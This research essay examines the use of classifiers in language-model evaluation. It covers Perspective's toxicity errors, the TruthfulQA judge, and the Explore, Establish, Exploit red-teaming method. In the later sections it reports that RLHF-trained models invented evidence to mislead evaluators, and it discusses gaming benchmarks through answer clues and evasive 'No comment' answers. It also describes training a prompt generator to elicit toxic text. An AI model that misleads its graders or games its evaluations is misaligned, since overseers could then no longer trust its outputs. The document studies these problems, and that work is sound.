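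The most thorough comparison from this period is *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), by Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on web text and tried to make it less toxic. One method was to remove documents that Perspective scored above a threshold and train a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents. They also generated up to four continuations and used a second classifier to pick an acceptable one, and they tried steering the model away from toxic text while it wrote.

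These methods worked well by the automatic metrics. Combining the strictest training filter with the output filter cut the probability of toxicity from 0.44 to 0.01 after harmless prompts, and from 0.87 to 0.08 after toxic ones. Because the metrics left so little room for improvement, the researchers asked whether people would see the same progress.

The researchers prepared 300 continuations from each version of the model. Detoxified models produce few high-scoring texts, so the researchers oversampled these and weighted the results to correct for it. At least three people from a pool of 49 read each continuation with its prompt and judged whether it added to the prompt's toxicity. The researchers counted "toxic" and "very toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, dropped the few "not sure" answers, and took the average. The raters agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48.

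On average, people's ratings fell when Perspective's scores fell, and both ranked the versions of the model in broadly the same order. Perspective could therefore show that one model was much less toxic than another, but it was far less reliable on individual texts. As detoxification became stronger, people judged a smaller share of the continuations that scored above 0.75 to be toxic, and for the most heavily detoxified models most of these high scores were false positives. Of the continuations that scored above 0.5 from the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

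Some of the false positives came from the test's 20-token limit on continuations, which can cut a word short. Welbl and colleagues noticed that a fragment such as "ass" could trigger the classifier. When they used longer continuations and removed incomplete sentences, Perspective's scores tended to agree more with human ratings.

### Why success makes the measurement worse

As a model's toxic outputs become rarer, false positives make up a larger share of what a classifier flags, so a toxicity score that is accurate for a toxic model can be inaccurate for a detoxified one. If detoxification leaves 20 toxic continuations in 10,000, a classifier that catches 80% of toxic continuations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will flag 16 toxic continuations and about 100 harmless ones.

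When only 16 of the 116 continuations that a classifier flags are toxic, removing all the toxic ones would still leave 100 flags. A developer could reduce the number much further by making the model avoid harmless subjects that trigger the classifier, such as gay people. Continued pressure to lower the score therefore rewards the model for avoiding those subjects.

Welbl and colleagues found signs of this problem. All the filtered models became worse at predicting ordinary text, and the most strictly filtered one did about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The decline was greater for text about actresses than about actors, and for text about Hispanic Americans and other minority groups than about European Americans. It was also greater for tweets in African American English than for tweets in the English more typical of white Americans. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks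 Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports the same pattern for dialect and for mentions of minority groups.

### Which texts Perspective gets wrong

Toxicity classifiers were known from the start to score harmless mentions of minority groups too high. In a presentation, Jigsaw listed harmless sentences with the scores that a simply trained classifier gave them. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, and a neutral definition of the word "Muslim" scored 0.46. People often attack these groups online, so the words for them appear unusually often in toxic comments, and the classifier learned to treat the words themselves as a sign of toxicity.

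Jigsaw tried to fix this by also training on harmless sentences from Wikipedia articles that contained such words. According to Rieder and Skop, Jigsaw measured the problem with a list of 51 identity terms, and the fix worked well for those terms. The fix can't be expected to help with groups that Jigsaw left off the list. The many false positives containing "gay" in the DeepMind study, years after Jigsaw began this work, suggest that it didn't fully solve the problem even for well-known terms.

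Dialect causes a similar error. Sap, Card and colleagues, in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on widely used collections of labelled tweets. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English.

It is less clear how much this matters for text that a language model writes. Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts and found that the probability of a classifier rating at least one of 25 continuations toxic was 0.72 after tweets in African American English and 0.59 after the others. Human raters, who judged single continuations, saw almost no difference, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10. The researchers took this contrast as a warning against relying on automatic scores. But if all prompts carried equal risk, the classifier's figures would correspond to about 5% and 3.5% of single continuations.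 The human study, with 100 continuations in each group, was too small to detect a difference of that size.

Slurs are hard to classify because members of the insulted group sometimes use them in a friendly or defiant way. *HateCheck* (2020), a collection of short test cases for hate speech detectors, includes 51 harmless sentences that each contain one of three such slurs for Black or gay people. Perspective got all 51 wrong. This is plainly a fault when moderating people's comments, but it may not be one when grading chatbots. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity of its own and so can't safely use these words as a member of the group would, though they accept that some applications may be exceptions.

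Counterspeech, which quotes or describes hateful claims to reject them, matters more for chatbots. A good reply to a racist question may have to repeat the stereotype it refutes. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on hateful statements and on experts' answers to them. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the answers and missed 37% of the hateful statements. GPT-4, given written instructions, wrongly flagged 8.9% of the answers and missed 20% of the hateful statements. A chatbot's failure rate, as measured by Perspective, could therefore be higher if it argues with a bigot than if it refuses to reply.

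Toxicity classifiers make their largest errors on implicit hate, which expresses contempt for a group without slurs or swearing. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested Perspective and four other commercial services on datasets in which half the texts were hateful. The table shows Perspective's results.

| Dataset | Kind of text | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed | AUC |
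|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Long comments, mostly explicit | 3.3% | 20.9% | 0.97 |
| HateXplain | Short posts, mostly explicit | 42.3% | 20.6% | 0.70 |
| SBIC | Real posts with implied stereotypes | 21.8% | 55% | 0.74 |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written implicit hate | 1.2% | 75.4% | 0.83 |

Perspective did best on Civil Comments, which most resembles its training data. On ToxiGen, whose texts come from a language model, it missed three quarters of the hateful ones. Yet its AUC there was 0.83, so it usually gave a hateful text a higher score than a harmless one. Many hateful texts scored relatively high but stayed below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of them but produce more false flags elsewhere, and a researcher needs labelled examples of implicit hate to choose one.

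Some of the apparent errors occur because the classifiers are built to detect toxicity, while some tests label hate speech instead. A post that swears at a politician may be toxic without being hateful, so flagging it would count as a false positive in a test of hate speech. That could explain part of the 42.3% for HateXplain, but it can't explain the misses on ToxiGen, since most people would consider it toxic to say that a group is worthless.

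Other moderation services had the same weakness as Perspective. *Lost in Moderation* found that OpenAI's missed 53.4% of the hateful posts in SBIC, while Amazon's missed 25.1% of those in SBIC and 51.9% of those in ToxiGen. Newer methods haven't solved the problem. In 2026, Schouten and colleagues found that language models still had considerable difficulty working out what toxic Reddit comments implied, even when given the surrounding conversation.

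Perspective covers 18 languages but scores them inconsistently. Hartmann and colleagues cite one study in which German text received higher scores than comparable text in other languages, and another in which an abusive word scored 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English. If the same model seems more toxic in German than in Hindi, the difference may come from Perspective rather than the model. Finding out would require human labels in each language.

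### When the same tool filters and grades

A classifier's errors are harder to notice when a developer uses it both to filter training data and to evaluate the trained model. Hartmann and colleagues describe how companies including Google have used Perspective to remove toxic documents before training a language model. If a company then uses Perspective to evaluate that model, the evaluation counts the filter's errors as successes.

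If Perspective gives a high score to a harmless forum post by a gay writer, the filter removes that post and others like it, and the model writes fewer texts of that kind. Perspective then flags fewer of the model's texts, so the reported toxicity falls even though the model has lost only harmless language. Implicit hate, by contrast, gets a low score, so the filter keeps it, the model learns to write more of it, and Perspective gives those texts low scores too.

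Welbl and colleagues recognised the risk and used a separate classifier to filter their model's output. However, they filtered the training data with Perspective because it most closely matched the automatic evaluation. Their human raters provided the independent check that revealed the false positives. Even the separate classifier wasn't fully independent, since it was trained on the Civil Comments dataset, and Jigsaw added the toxicity labels to that dataset.

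In a 2026 experiment, for example, Surana and colleagues tested DExperts, a method that steers GPT-2 by comparing the predictions of two helper models, one trained on toxic comments and one on harmless comments from a Jigsaw dataset. Perspective classified 100% of the continuations on RealToxicityPrompts as safe. The helper models and Perspective were all trained on labels collected by Jigsaw, so the score shows that DExperts avoids what Jigsaw's raters considered toxic. It is weaker evidence that other readers would find nothing toxic.

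The researchers also tried prompts from ToxiGen, and the share of safe outputs fell to 98.5%. They interpret the drop as a weakness of DExperts against implicit hate. But in the 2025 audit, Perspective missed about three quarters of ToxiGen's hateful texts and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. If its error rates were similar here, most of the 1.5% of outputs it flagged could be harmless. If it flagged no harmless outputs but still missed three quarters of the toxic ones, the true failure rate would be about 6%. Without human labels, the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

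### Scores that changed over time

Comparisons between models also require the classifier to stay the same. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, did not announce every update and did not let users choose an older version. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effects by submitting old texts to Perspective again.

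They started with the prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. In the published data from 2020, 21,744 prompts counted as toxic, but by February 2023 only 11,676 did. The researchers describe this as a fall of 49%, although their counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

Many of the changes were improvements. The toxicity score for the opening "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the score for a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Scores for some texts with unusual swearwords rose sharply. A website moderator would welcome such corrections, but a researcher who compares a new score with one from 2020 may mistake a change in the classifier for a change in the language model.

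HELM added language models at different times, so their toxicity scores came from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs when the benchmark was only about six months old. The share of outputs that counted as toxic changed for 13 of the 37 models, and 24 models changed places in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd, although its toxic share only fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many models' scores were so close that a small change moved them several places. The least toxic models mostly stayed near the top, so the ranking was still useful for finding large differences between models, but not small ones.

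The problem was more serious for research on detoxification, because papers often copied the results of rival methods from earlier publications. The expected maximum toxicity of one method, UDDIA, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when researchers rescored the same texts only months after publication. A new method no better than UDDIA could therefore have appeared almost ten percentage points better just because it was tested later.

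Pozzobon and colleagues recommended publishing all model outputs, recording the date of scoring, and rescoring every text in a comparison at the same time. For benchmarks that grow over the years, they suggested a fixed set of control texts. If the scores of these texts change, the maintainers know they must rescore the older models.

### Why researchers kept using it

Perspective was free and scored a text in about a tenth of a second. The full RealToxicityPrompts test produces 2.5 million continuations for each language model. Collecting three human labels per continuation, at the 8 cents per label that Hakimi and colleagues paid, would cost $600,000 per model. Automatic grading made the test affordable, and using the same prompts and grader let different groups compare their results, at least when they scored the continuations at about the same time.

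Jigsaw was also more open than most of its competitors. It published descriptions of its models, advice on thresholds and large sets of labelled comments. It reported its models' problem with identity terms and ran a public competition to reduce it. As Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge, this openness is one reason so many of Perspective's faults are known. A closed service with fewer published faults may simply have received less scrutiny.

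Researchers also had no obviously better free alternative to Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues cite a comparison on real-world posts in which Perspective detected hate speech very poorly but still outperformed academic classifiers. Researchers could reasonably use it to detect large differences in explicit abuse if somebody checked a sample by hand. Using it to rank models that already produced almost no flagged text was much harder to justify.

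### The closure and the replacements

Perspective's last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. It names no successor and offers no help with moving to another service, noting only that Perspective has inspired other tools.

After that date, nobody will be able to score a new language model's output with Perspective or repeat an old measurement. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that developers of a new classifier can run it on the same texts and see where its scores differ.

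The closest open substitute is Detoxify, a set of classifiers that anyone can download and keep unchanged. It was trained on data from Jigsaw's three public competitions, so its definition of toxicity is much the same. It covers seven languages. Its developers warn that it tends to classify swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intention.

OpenAI offers a free moderation endpoint, an online service that scores text in thirteen categories. Adopting it would be easy but would again mean depending on one company. Hartmann and colleagues point out that users access it through a name that always refers to the latest model, so OpenAI can replace the classifier without changing the name.

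Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma solve some of these problems. Researchers can store a fixed copy of the model and write their own definition of a failure into the policy it applies. But two groups that use the same guard model with different policies are measuring different things, so researchers have to publish the policy with the result. Guard models can also miss implicit hate. Surana and colleagues cite work in which Llama Guard and ShieldGemma often classified hateful metaphors as harmless.

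Researchers can also classify text with a general language model given written instructions, and its lower error rates on counterspeech are encouraging. Hartmann and colleagues advise those who do this to publish the model's settings and instructions. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with downloadable weights reported alongside them.

The choice of replacement will affect the results. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems, including Perspective, the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral, and general models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They built test sentences by combining "all" or "some" with the name of a group and a hateful phrase, sometimes adding a call for hostility or harm. The systems often classified the same sentence differently. According to a summary by the Annenberg School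 for Communication, their classifications were more consistent for groups defined by race, gender or sexual orientation than for those defined by education, class or personal interests. Mistral's endpoint was the most likely to label a sentence as hate speech.

A laboratory that replaces Perspective with one of these tools may therefore report a different failure rate even if its language model hasn't changed. To find out how much of the difference comes from the new tool, the laboratory has to score the same outputs with both tools before the end of December.

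## Can a classifier trained on human verdicts tell true answers from false ones?

Human verdicts are good evidence of toxicity because toxicity depends largely on how people react to a text. But the truth of a statement doesn't depend on what people think, so if every rater believes the same false statement, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to accept it.

### Two standards of truth

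A researcher who wants to count false answers can treat a statement as true if it matches the facts or if a typical person would call it true. The two standards give the same result for obvious statements but not for misconceptions or little-known facts.

| | A typical person would call it true | A typical person would not call it true |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Obvious truth: a mirror breaks if you smash it | Obscure truth: chameleons change colour to regulate their temperature |
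| **False** | Popular misconception: an earthworm cut in half becomes two earthworms | Obvious falsehood: drawing a pentagram makes the devil possess you |

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used the first standard in *TruthfulQA*. They counted a claim as true only if it was literally true of the real world, and usually required reliable public evidence. "Libras have friendly personalities" therefore counts as false, even though it is true according to astrology. Casper and colleagues used the second standard in their red teaming, asking people what was common knowledge.

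Raters can judge answers faster if they rely on what they already believe instead of looking anything up. A classifier trained on those judgments can catch obvious falsehoods, but it will tend to accept popular misconceptions and reject obscure truths.

### TruthfulQA and its judge

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wrote them to draw out popular misconceptions that models learn by imitating human writing. GPT-3, for example, answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack. The best model they tested in 2021 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Those models are out of date, but researchers still use the questions and versions of the grading method.

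Lin and colleagues graded the answers themselves, using true and false reference answers they had written from sources. Because this was slow, they also fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to do the grading and called it GPT-judge. They trained it on about 6,900 reference answers and 15,500 answers from language models, each paired with its question and labeled true or false. The human verdicts here came from researchers who had already looked up the facts.

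The researchers trained the judge on answers from three of their four families of language models and tested it on the fourth. They reported that it agreed with their own labels on 90% to 96% of answers. Some individual results were lower, down to 79.8% when they prompted GPT-3 to write longer answers. The judge was right on 89.5% of the human participant's answers.

About 80% of the answers from the largest GPT-3 were false, so a program that called every answer false would have been right about 80% of the time. The judge did much better, at 96%. But on the human's answers, 94% of which were true, a program that called every answer true would have been right more often than the judge.

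The judge classified some correct, carefully explained human answers as false. In one, a person explained that Earth's gravity reaches the International Space Station but that the station's motion makes astronauts feel weightless. Lin and colleagues found that the judge did poorly on long answers, indirect answers and answers with qualifications. Modern chatbots often give answers like these.

The judge was better at estimating the overall share of truthful answers than at grading individual answers, because its errors partly cancelled out. For each of the 19 combinations of model and prompt, its estimate was within about five percentage points of the researchers' figure.

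### Why "No comment" counts as truthful

Lin and colleagues call an answer truthful if it asserts nothing false. "No comment" and "I don't know" therefore count as truthful, even if the model could have given the right answer. A model that answered "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness.

The researchers fine-tuned a second classifier, GPT-info, to predict whether an answer provides relevant information. The best model was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. The smallest model in the UnifiedQA family was also truthful on 58%, but both truthful and informative on only 8%. The human participant gave truthful and informative answers to 87% of questions.

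A red team looking for false statements can reasonably count a refusal as harmless. But a developer who trains a model only to make fewer false statements may get one that avoids answering.

### Would the judge work on new questions?

Lin and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy on new models but not on new questions. They included all 817 questions in its training data because they intended it only for grading answers to those questions. The final judge was trained on an average of about 27 labelled answers per question. Even in the tests on a new family of models, its training data included the reference answers and other models' answers to the same questions.

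A judge with this training can recognise that a new answer resembles one labelled false, without needing to know whether coughing stops heart attacks. This kind of matching can be accurate. The researchers used BLEURT, a program that measures how similar two texts are in meaning, to compare models' answers with reference answers, and it was right on 91% of the largest GPT-3's answers. On the smallest UnifiedQA model's answers, BLEURT was right on only 58% while the judge was right on 87%, so the judge had learned more than simple matching.

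Research on related classifiers gives little reason to expect good results on new topics. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) concludes that a judge fine-tuned on one task becomes a specialised classifier that fits its training data too closely to be useful on other tasks.

Some researchers have trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that a probe trained on TruthfulQA did well on held-out TruthfulQA questions but fell close to chance on some other datasets. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes trained on one of seven datasets usually did much worse on the others. Probes work differently from text classifiers, but these results show that a classifier can separate true from false answers on one dataset without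 learning a general test of truth.

### Can the wording give the answer away?

A classifier may also learn how true answers are usually worded. Lee, Arockiaraj and Jin (2023), in *Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response*, trained classifiers on 220 features of style, such as the number of adjectives, and ignored what the answers claimed. Their classifier for the largest GPT-3 was right on 75.6% of TruthfulQA answers. However, about 77% of that model's answers were false, so labeling every answer false would have been slightly more accurate.

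When Lee and colleagues trained the classifier on TruthfulQA and tested it on school science questions, or the reverse, accuracy fell to about 25%, far worse than guessing. This is likely because the classifier had mostly learned which label was more common in its training data, and the other dataset had the opposite balance. The researchers acknowledged that the classifier often favoured one label.

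TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version had a different weakness. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without using the question. Several wrong options were often paraphrases of each other, so the option that differed from them was likely to be right.

The benchmark's creators responded in *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* with a version that offers one true and one false answer. They also checked whether language models had been using the trick. If the extra options had helped, capable models should have scored higher on the old version, but nearly all scored higher on the new one. Past results were therefore probably sound, though the creators recommended the new version in case future models learned to exploit the old one.

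The new version still contains clues to which answers are true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six simple features of each answer, including its length and number of negative words. It identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. The number of negative words was the most useful feature. According to the project's page, 25% of true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

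Even a well-made benchmark can contain such clues. The questions here are about misconceptions, so "No" is often the right answer. Namjoo and colleagues also cite a fine-tuned language model that reached 83% from the answer choices alone, but a language model can use general knowledge to classify an answer like "coughing stops heart attacks" without seeing the question. The six-feature classifier can't draw on general knowledge, so its result is clearer evidence of a problem.

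Trained judges can pick up these clues because their training data includes the reference answers. A judge could learn that answers beginning with "No" tend to be true and then accept "No, vaccines are not safe". Namjoo and colleagues reduced the risk by removing the pairs that most strengthened the pattern. In the remaining 476 pairs, the six features barely separate true answers from false ones.

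### Successors and other languages

The original judge is no longer available because OpenAI shut down the GPT-3 models it was built on, according to *TruthFlow* (2025). Researchers have since built replacements from models that anyone can download. In *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* (2024), Liu, Wu and colleagues translated the questions and training data into eight more languages and fine-tuned Mistral-7B to grade truthfulness and informativeness.

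*Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) compared several replacement judges with human graders. Professional translators put TruthfulQA into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. The researchers then graded 400 responses in each language, 100 from each of four models, and calculated the kappa between each judge's labels and their own.

| Judge and language of its training data | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
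|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, English only | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct, English only | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct, all five languages | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, all five languages | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Machine-translated training data improved the Gemma judge in every language, including English. The best judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, although the comparison between people used only 50 responses per language. The researchers chose that judge because it had the highest agreement on these responses, so its kappa would probably be a little lower on new ones. Its training data covered the same questions, so the study tests transfer to new models and languages but not to new topics.

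The judge may also have labelled too many answers truthful. In 14 of 15 comparisons, it gave the three chatbots higher truthfulness rates on the full benchmark than people had given them on the 100-question sample, though the sample may have been harder than the rest of the benchmark.

Judges for informativeness did much worse. When Calvo Figueras and colleagues tested them on chatbots, their agreement with people was very low, and many identified no uninformative responses. Chatbots gave few such responses, which tends to lower kappa. On a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, the best judge reached a kappa of 0.78.

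Informativeness also matters when comparing truthfulness across languages. People judged 36% of the base model's English answers and 58% of its Spanish ones truthful, but 33% of the Spanish answers were uninformative, compared with 2% of the English ones. If all the uninformative answers counted as truthful, about 34% of the English answers and 25% of the Spanish ones were both truthful and informative.

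### Raters can't label what they can't check

Most projects don't have researchers who look up every answer in advance. If raters can't recognise a false answer, the classifier learns their mistake. Suppose raters accept 80 of 200 false answers as true. A classifier that predicted the raters' labels perfectly would miss those 80, but its measured accuracy would be 100%, because the test labels contain the same mistakes. Adding raters wouldn't help if they all found the same answers convincing.

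*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people detect bad advice. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the opening conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, participants learned to follow the helpful assistant far more often than the unhelpful one (67% against 21%). Raters who label texts usually don't get this feedback. Without it, the unhelpful assistant persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the helpful one.

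Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* whether training can make errors harder to detect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will approve of, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A convincing wrong answer can earn as much reward as a correct one.

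The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. They trained it with two reward models, one learned from general preferences between chatbot replies and the other from human judgements of similar arguments. In the second task, a model wrote computer programs. Its reward depended on whether the programs passed two simple tests, chosen to imitate how people check code.

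Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how often they judged wrongly overall, and how often they accepted a wrong answer or program.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
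|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were wrong, before RLHF | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Judgements that were wrong, after RLHF | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before RLHF | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, after RLHF | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

Training made the models barely more accurate, but people approved of their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In one case, the evaluators did worse than chance. The trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The evaluators spent at least as much time on these outputs, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

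In the programming task, people's verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with whether the programs worked, so agreement between raters didn't show that they were right. A classifier trained on such verdicts could agree well with people and still judge correctness poorly.

The ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* later challenged the explanation for these results. It reports that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward models didn't receive the passages at all. Because the language model often couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward model had no passage to check the answers against, the best remaining strategy was to sound convincing.

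When the re-examiners supplied the full passages and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They repeated only the reading task with the general reward and didn't repeat the human study. ICLR Blogposts acknowledges that the general risk remains plausible. The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but the evaluators did accept most of the wrong answers from a persuasive model.

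A falsehood classifier can have the same flaw as the reward model. If it receives an answer without evidence and hasn't learned the relevant facts, it can only judge whether the answer sounds right. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a similar point about references, which someone has to check to tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides more evidence that approval and accuracy can diverge. In that study, RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but it also increased misleading language, including unverified claims.

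### Checking answers against evidence

Researchers can give an evaluator the correct answer and ask whether the model's answer matches it, instead of training a classifier to predict verdicts. *TruthFlow* did this with GPT-4, including TruthfulQA's true and false reference answers in the prompt. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that language models grading without reference answers agreed poorly with human graders, and recommends matching against a reference.

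Judges make mistakes even when given lists of correct answers. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having prompted judges and other automatic graders mark answers to 400 trivia questions. It measured agreement with Scott's pi, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. People scored 0.96 and the best judge, Llama 3 70B, scored about 0.88. The best judges' scores for models differed from human scores by up to five percentage points. Some weaker judges rejected answers that matched the reference word for word. Newer judges probably make fewer mistakes.

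Thakur and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, which counted an answer as correct if it contained one of the reference answers. Its agreement with people was only 0.64, but it ranked the nine models in almost the same order as people did (a correlation of 0.99). The method works for trivia, where the answer is often a name or a date, but it would fail on an answer that mentions a misconception in order to correct it.

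A red team that keeps inventing new questions has no reference answers, so the evaluator must find evidence itself. A typical system splits a response into separate claims, searches for documents about each one and decides whether they support it. Each step can fail, and if each succeeded 95% of the time, all three would succeed for only about 86% of claims. The documents can also be false, and *The Facade of Truth* (2026) shows that deceptive evidence can mislead language models.

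A trained classifier is still the better choice when researchers grade many models on the same questions. They can pay for careful labels once and then run the classifier on their own computers, where no company can withdraw it. It also suits automated searches because it is faster than looking up evidence. Human verdicts are the right training data for predicting what a typical person would call true, because a reference book can't show what people believe.

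For new factual questions, a classifier is more useful for choosing which answers to check against evidence than for judging whether they are true. Someone also has to check a random sample of the answers it accepts, because these may include convincing errors that it learned from its raters to accept.

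## What happened when a red team built its own classifiers from scratch?

Before a model's release, a red team often has only a rough idea of what kinds of harmful text the model will write. It may have no classifier for the behaviour that worries it, or only one trained on text unlike the model's. Casper and colleagues designed *Explore, Establish, Exploit* for this situation. They sampled text from two language models, built a toxicity classifier for one and a falsehood classifier for the other, and used the classifiers to search for prompts that produced more failures.

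"Explore" means collecting a varied sample of the target model's outputs. "Establish" means having people decide what counts as a failure and label the sample, then training a classifier on the labels. "Exploit" means training another model to write prompts whose responses the classifier will flag. Perez and colleagues had already shown how to run such a search, but they started with an existing classifier.

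### Toxicity, with a classifier in place of the raters

The target in the toxicity experiment was GPT-2-xl, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. It wrote whole paragraphs without a prompt, and the researchers split these into 80,000 sentences. (If they had sampled one sentence at a time, too many would have been opening sentences.)

The researchers chose 20,000 of the 80,000 sentences for variety, because a random sample would have consisted mostly of the model's most common kinds of sentence. They represented each sentence by the model's internal activity at its last token and sorted the sentences into 100 clusters with K-means, an algorithm that groups similar items. They then drew 200 sentences from each cluster. This gave rare kinds of text a better chance of reaching the raters, since a cluster of 4,000 sentences would contribute only 5% of its members, while a cluster of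 250 would contribute 80%.

An existing toxicity classifier, trained on comments from one of Jigsaw's public competitions, labelled these sentences in place of human raters. A sentence counted as toxic if it scored at least 0.1, and less than 1% of the sentences did. This gave fewer than 200 toxic examples, so the researchers added paraphrases to balance the two classes. They then trained an ensemble of five RoBERTa classifiers, which on average caught 76% of the toxic sentences in the validation set.

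For the search, the researchers trained GPT-2-large to write prompts by reinforcement learning. Its reward had two parts. One was the ensemble's confidence that the target's response was toxic. The other measured how much the prompts in a batch differed from each other, using the cosine distance between the target model's representations of them:

cosine distance = 1 − cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two lists of numbers that represent the prompts. Two prompts with the same representation have a distance of 0, so a generator that repeats itself loses this part of the reward.

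The researchers ran the search twice, and the stand-in classifier labelled an average of 31% of the responses toxic, compared with less than 1% of the unprompted sentences. The successful prompts were mostly about men, women, homosexuality and the police. These prompts were fairly mild and often ungrammatical, while the responses were more offensive and covered more subjects. When the researchers removed the diversity reward, the generator repeated a few common words and elicited no toxic responses.

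The search optimized prompts against the ensemble, but the final count used a different classifier, the one whose judgements the ensemble had been trained to predict. This was a strength of the check, because prompts that merely exploited the ensemble's own quirks would have failed it.

The check couldn't catch errors that the ensemble had learned from the stand-in. Classifiers trained on Jigsaw's comments tend to give high scores to harmless mentions of gay people, and homosexuality was one of the subjects the search settled on. The threshold of 0.1 was also very low. Several of the ten flagged responses printed in the paper are plainly hateful, but at least one is harmless, so a panel of people would probably have called fewer than 31% toxic.

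Using a stand-in made it easy to label every response and get a precise figure. It also removed the part of the method that the researchers considered most important, in which people look at a model's outputs and work out what they object to. The experiment therefore tests the sampling and the search, but not human labelling, which the falsehood experiment tested.

### Labelling what everybody knows

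The falsehood experiment targeted a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Without a prompt, the model rarely wrote sentences that could be judged true or false, so the researchers asked it for facts with openings such as "A random fact:" and "A counterintuitive fact:". They also trained a classifier to recognise factual claims and discarded the 15% of sentences that least resembled them, along with sentences that contained pronouns or didn't end in a full stop. They again used clustering to select 20,000 sentences from 80,000. OpenAI didn't give outsiders access to GPT-3's internal activity, so the researchers used a separate OpenAI model to represent the sentences.

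The red team searched only for obvious falsehoods, reasoning that blatant falsehoods and reasonable-sounding errors may need different remedies. Contractors from the labelling company Surge AI marked each statement "true" if a typical adult would find it accurate, and "false" if they would find it inaccurate, misleading or nonsensical. A third label, "neither", covered opinions, vague claims, statements without enough context, ungrammatical text and facts that are not common knowledge. To qualify, contractors had to answer six test questions correctly, such as whether a balloon expands when the air pressure inside it falls.

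The researchers published the statements and labels as CommonClaim. The contractors labelled statements by common knowledge, so they marked the misconception "Camels store water in twin bags called humps" as true. They marked a correct statement that the blue whale is the largest animal ever as "neither", because not everyone knows it.

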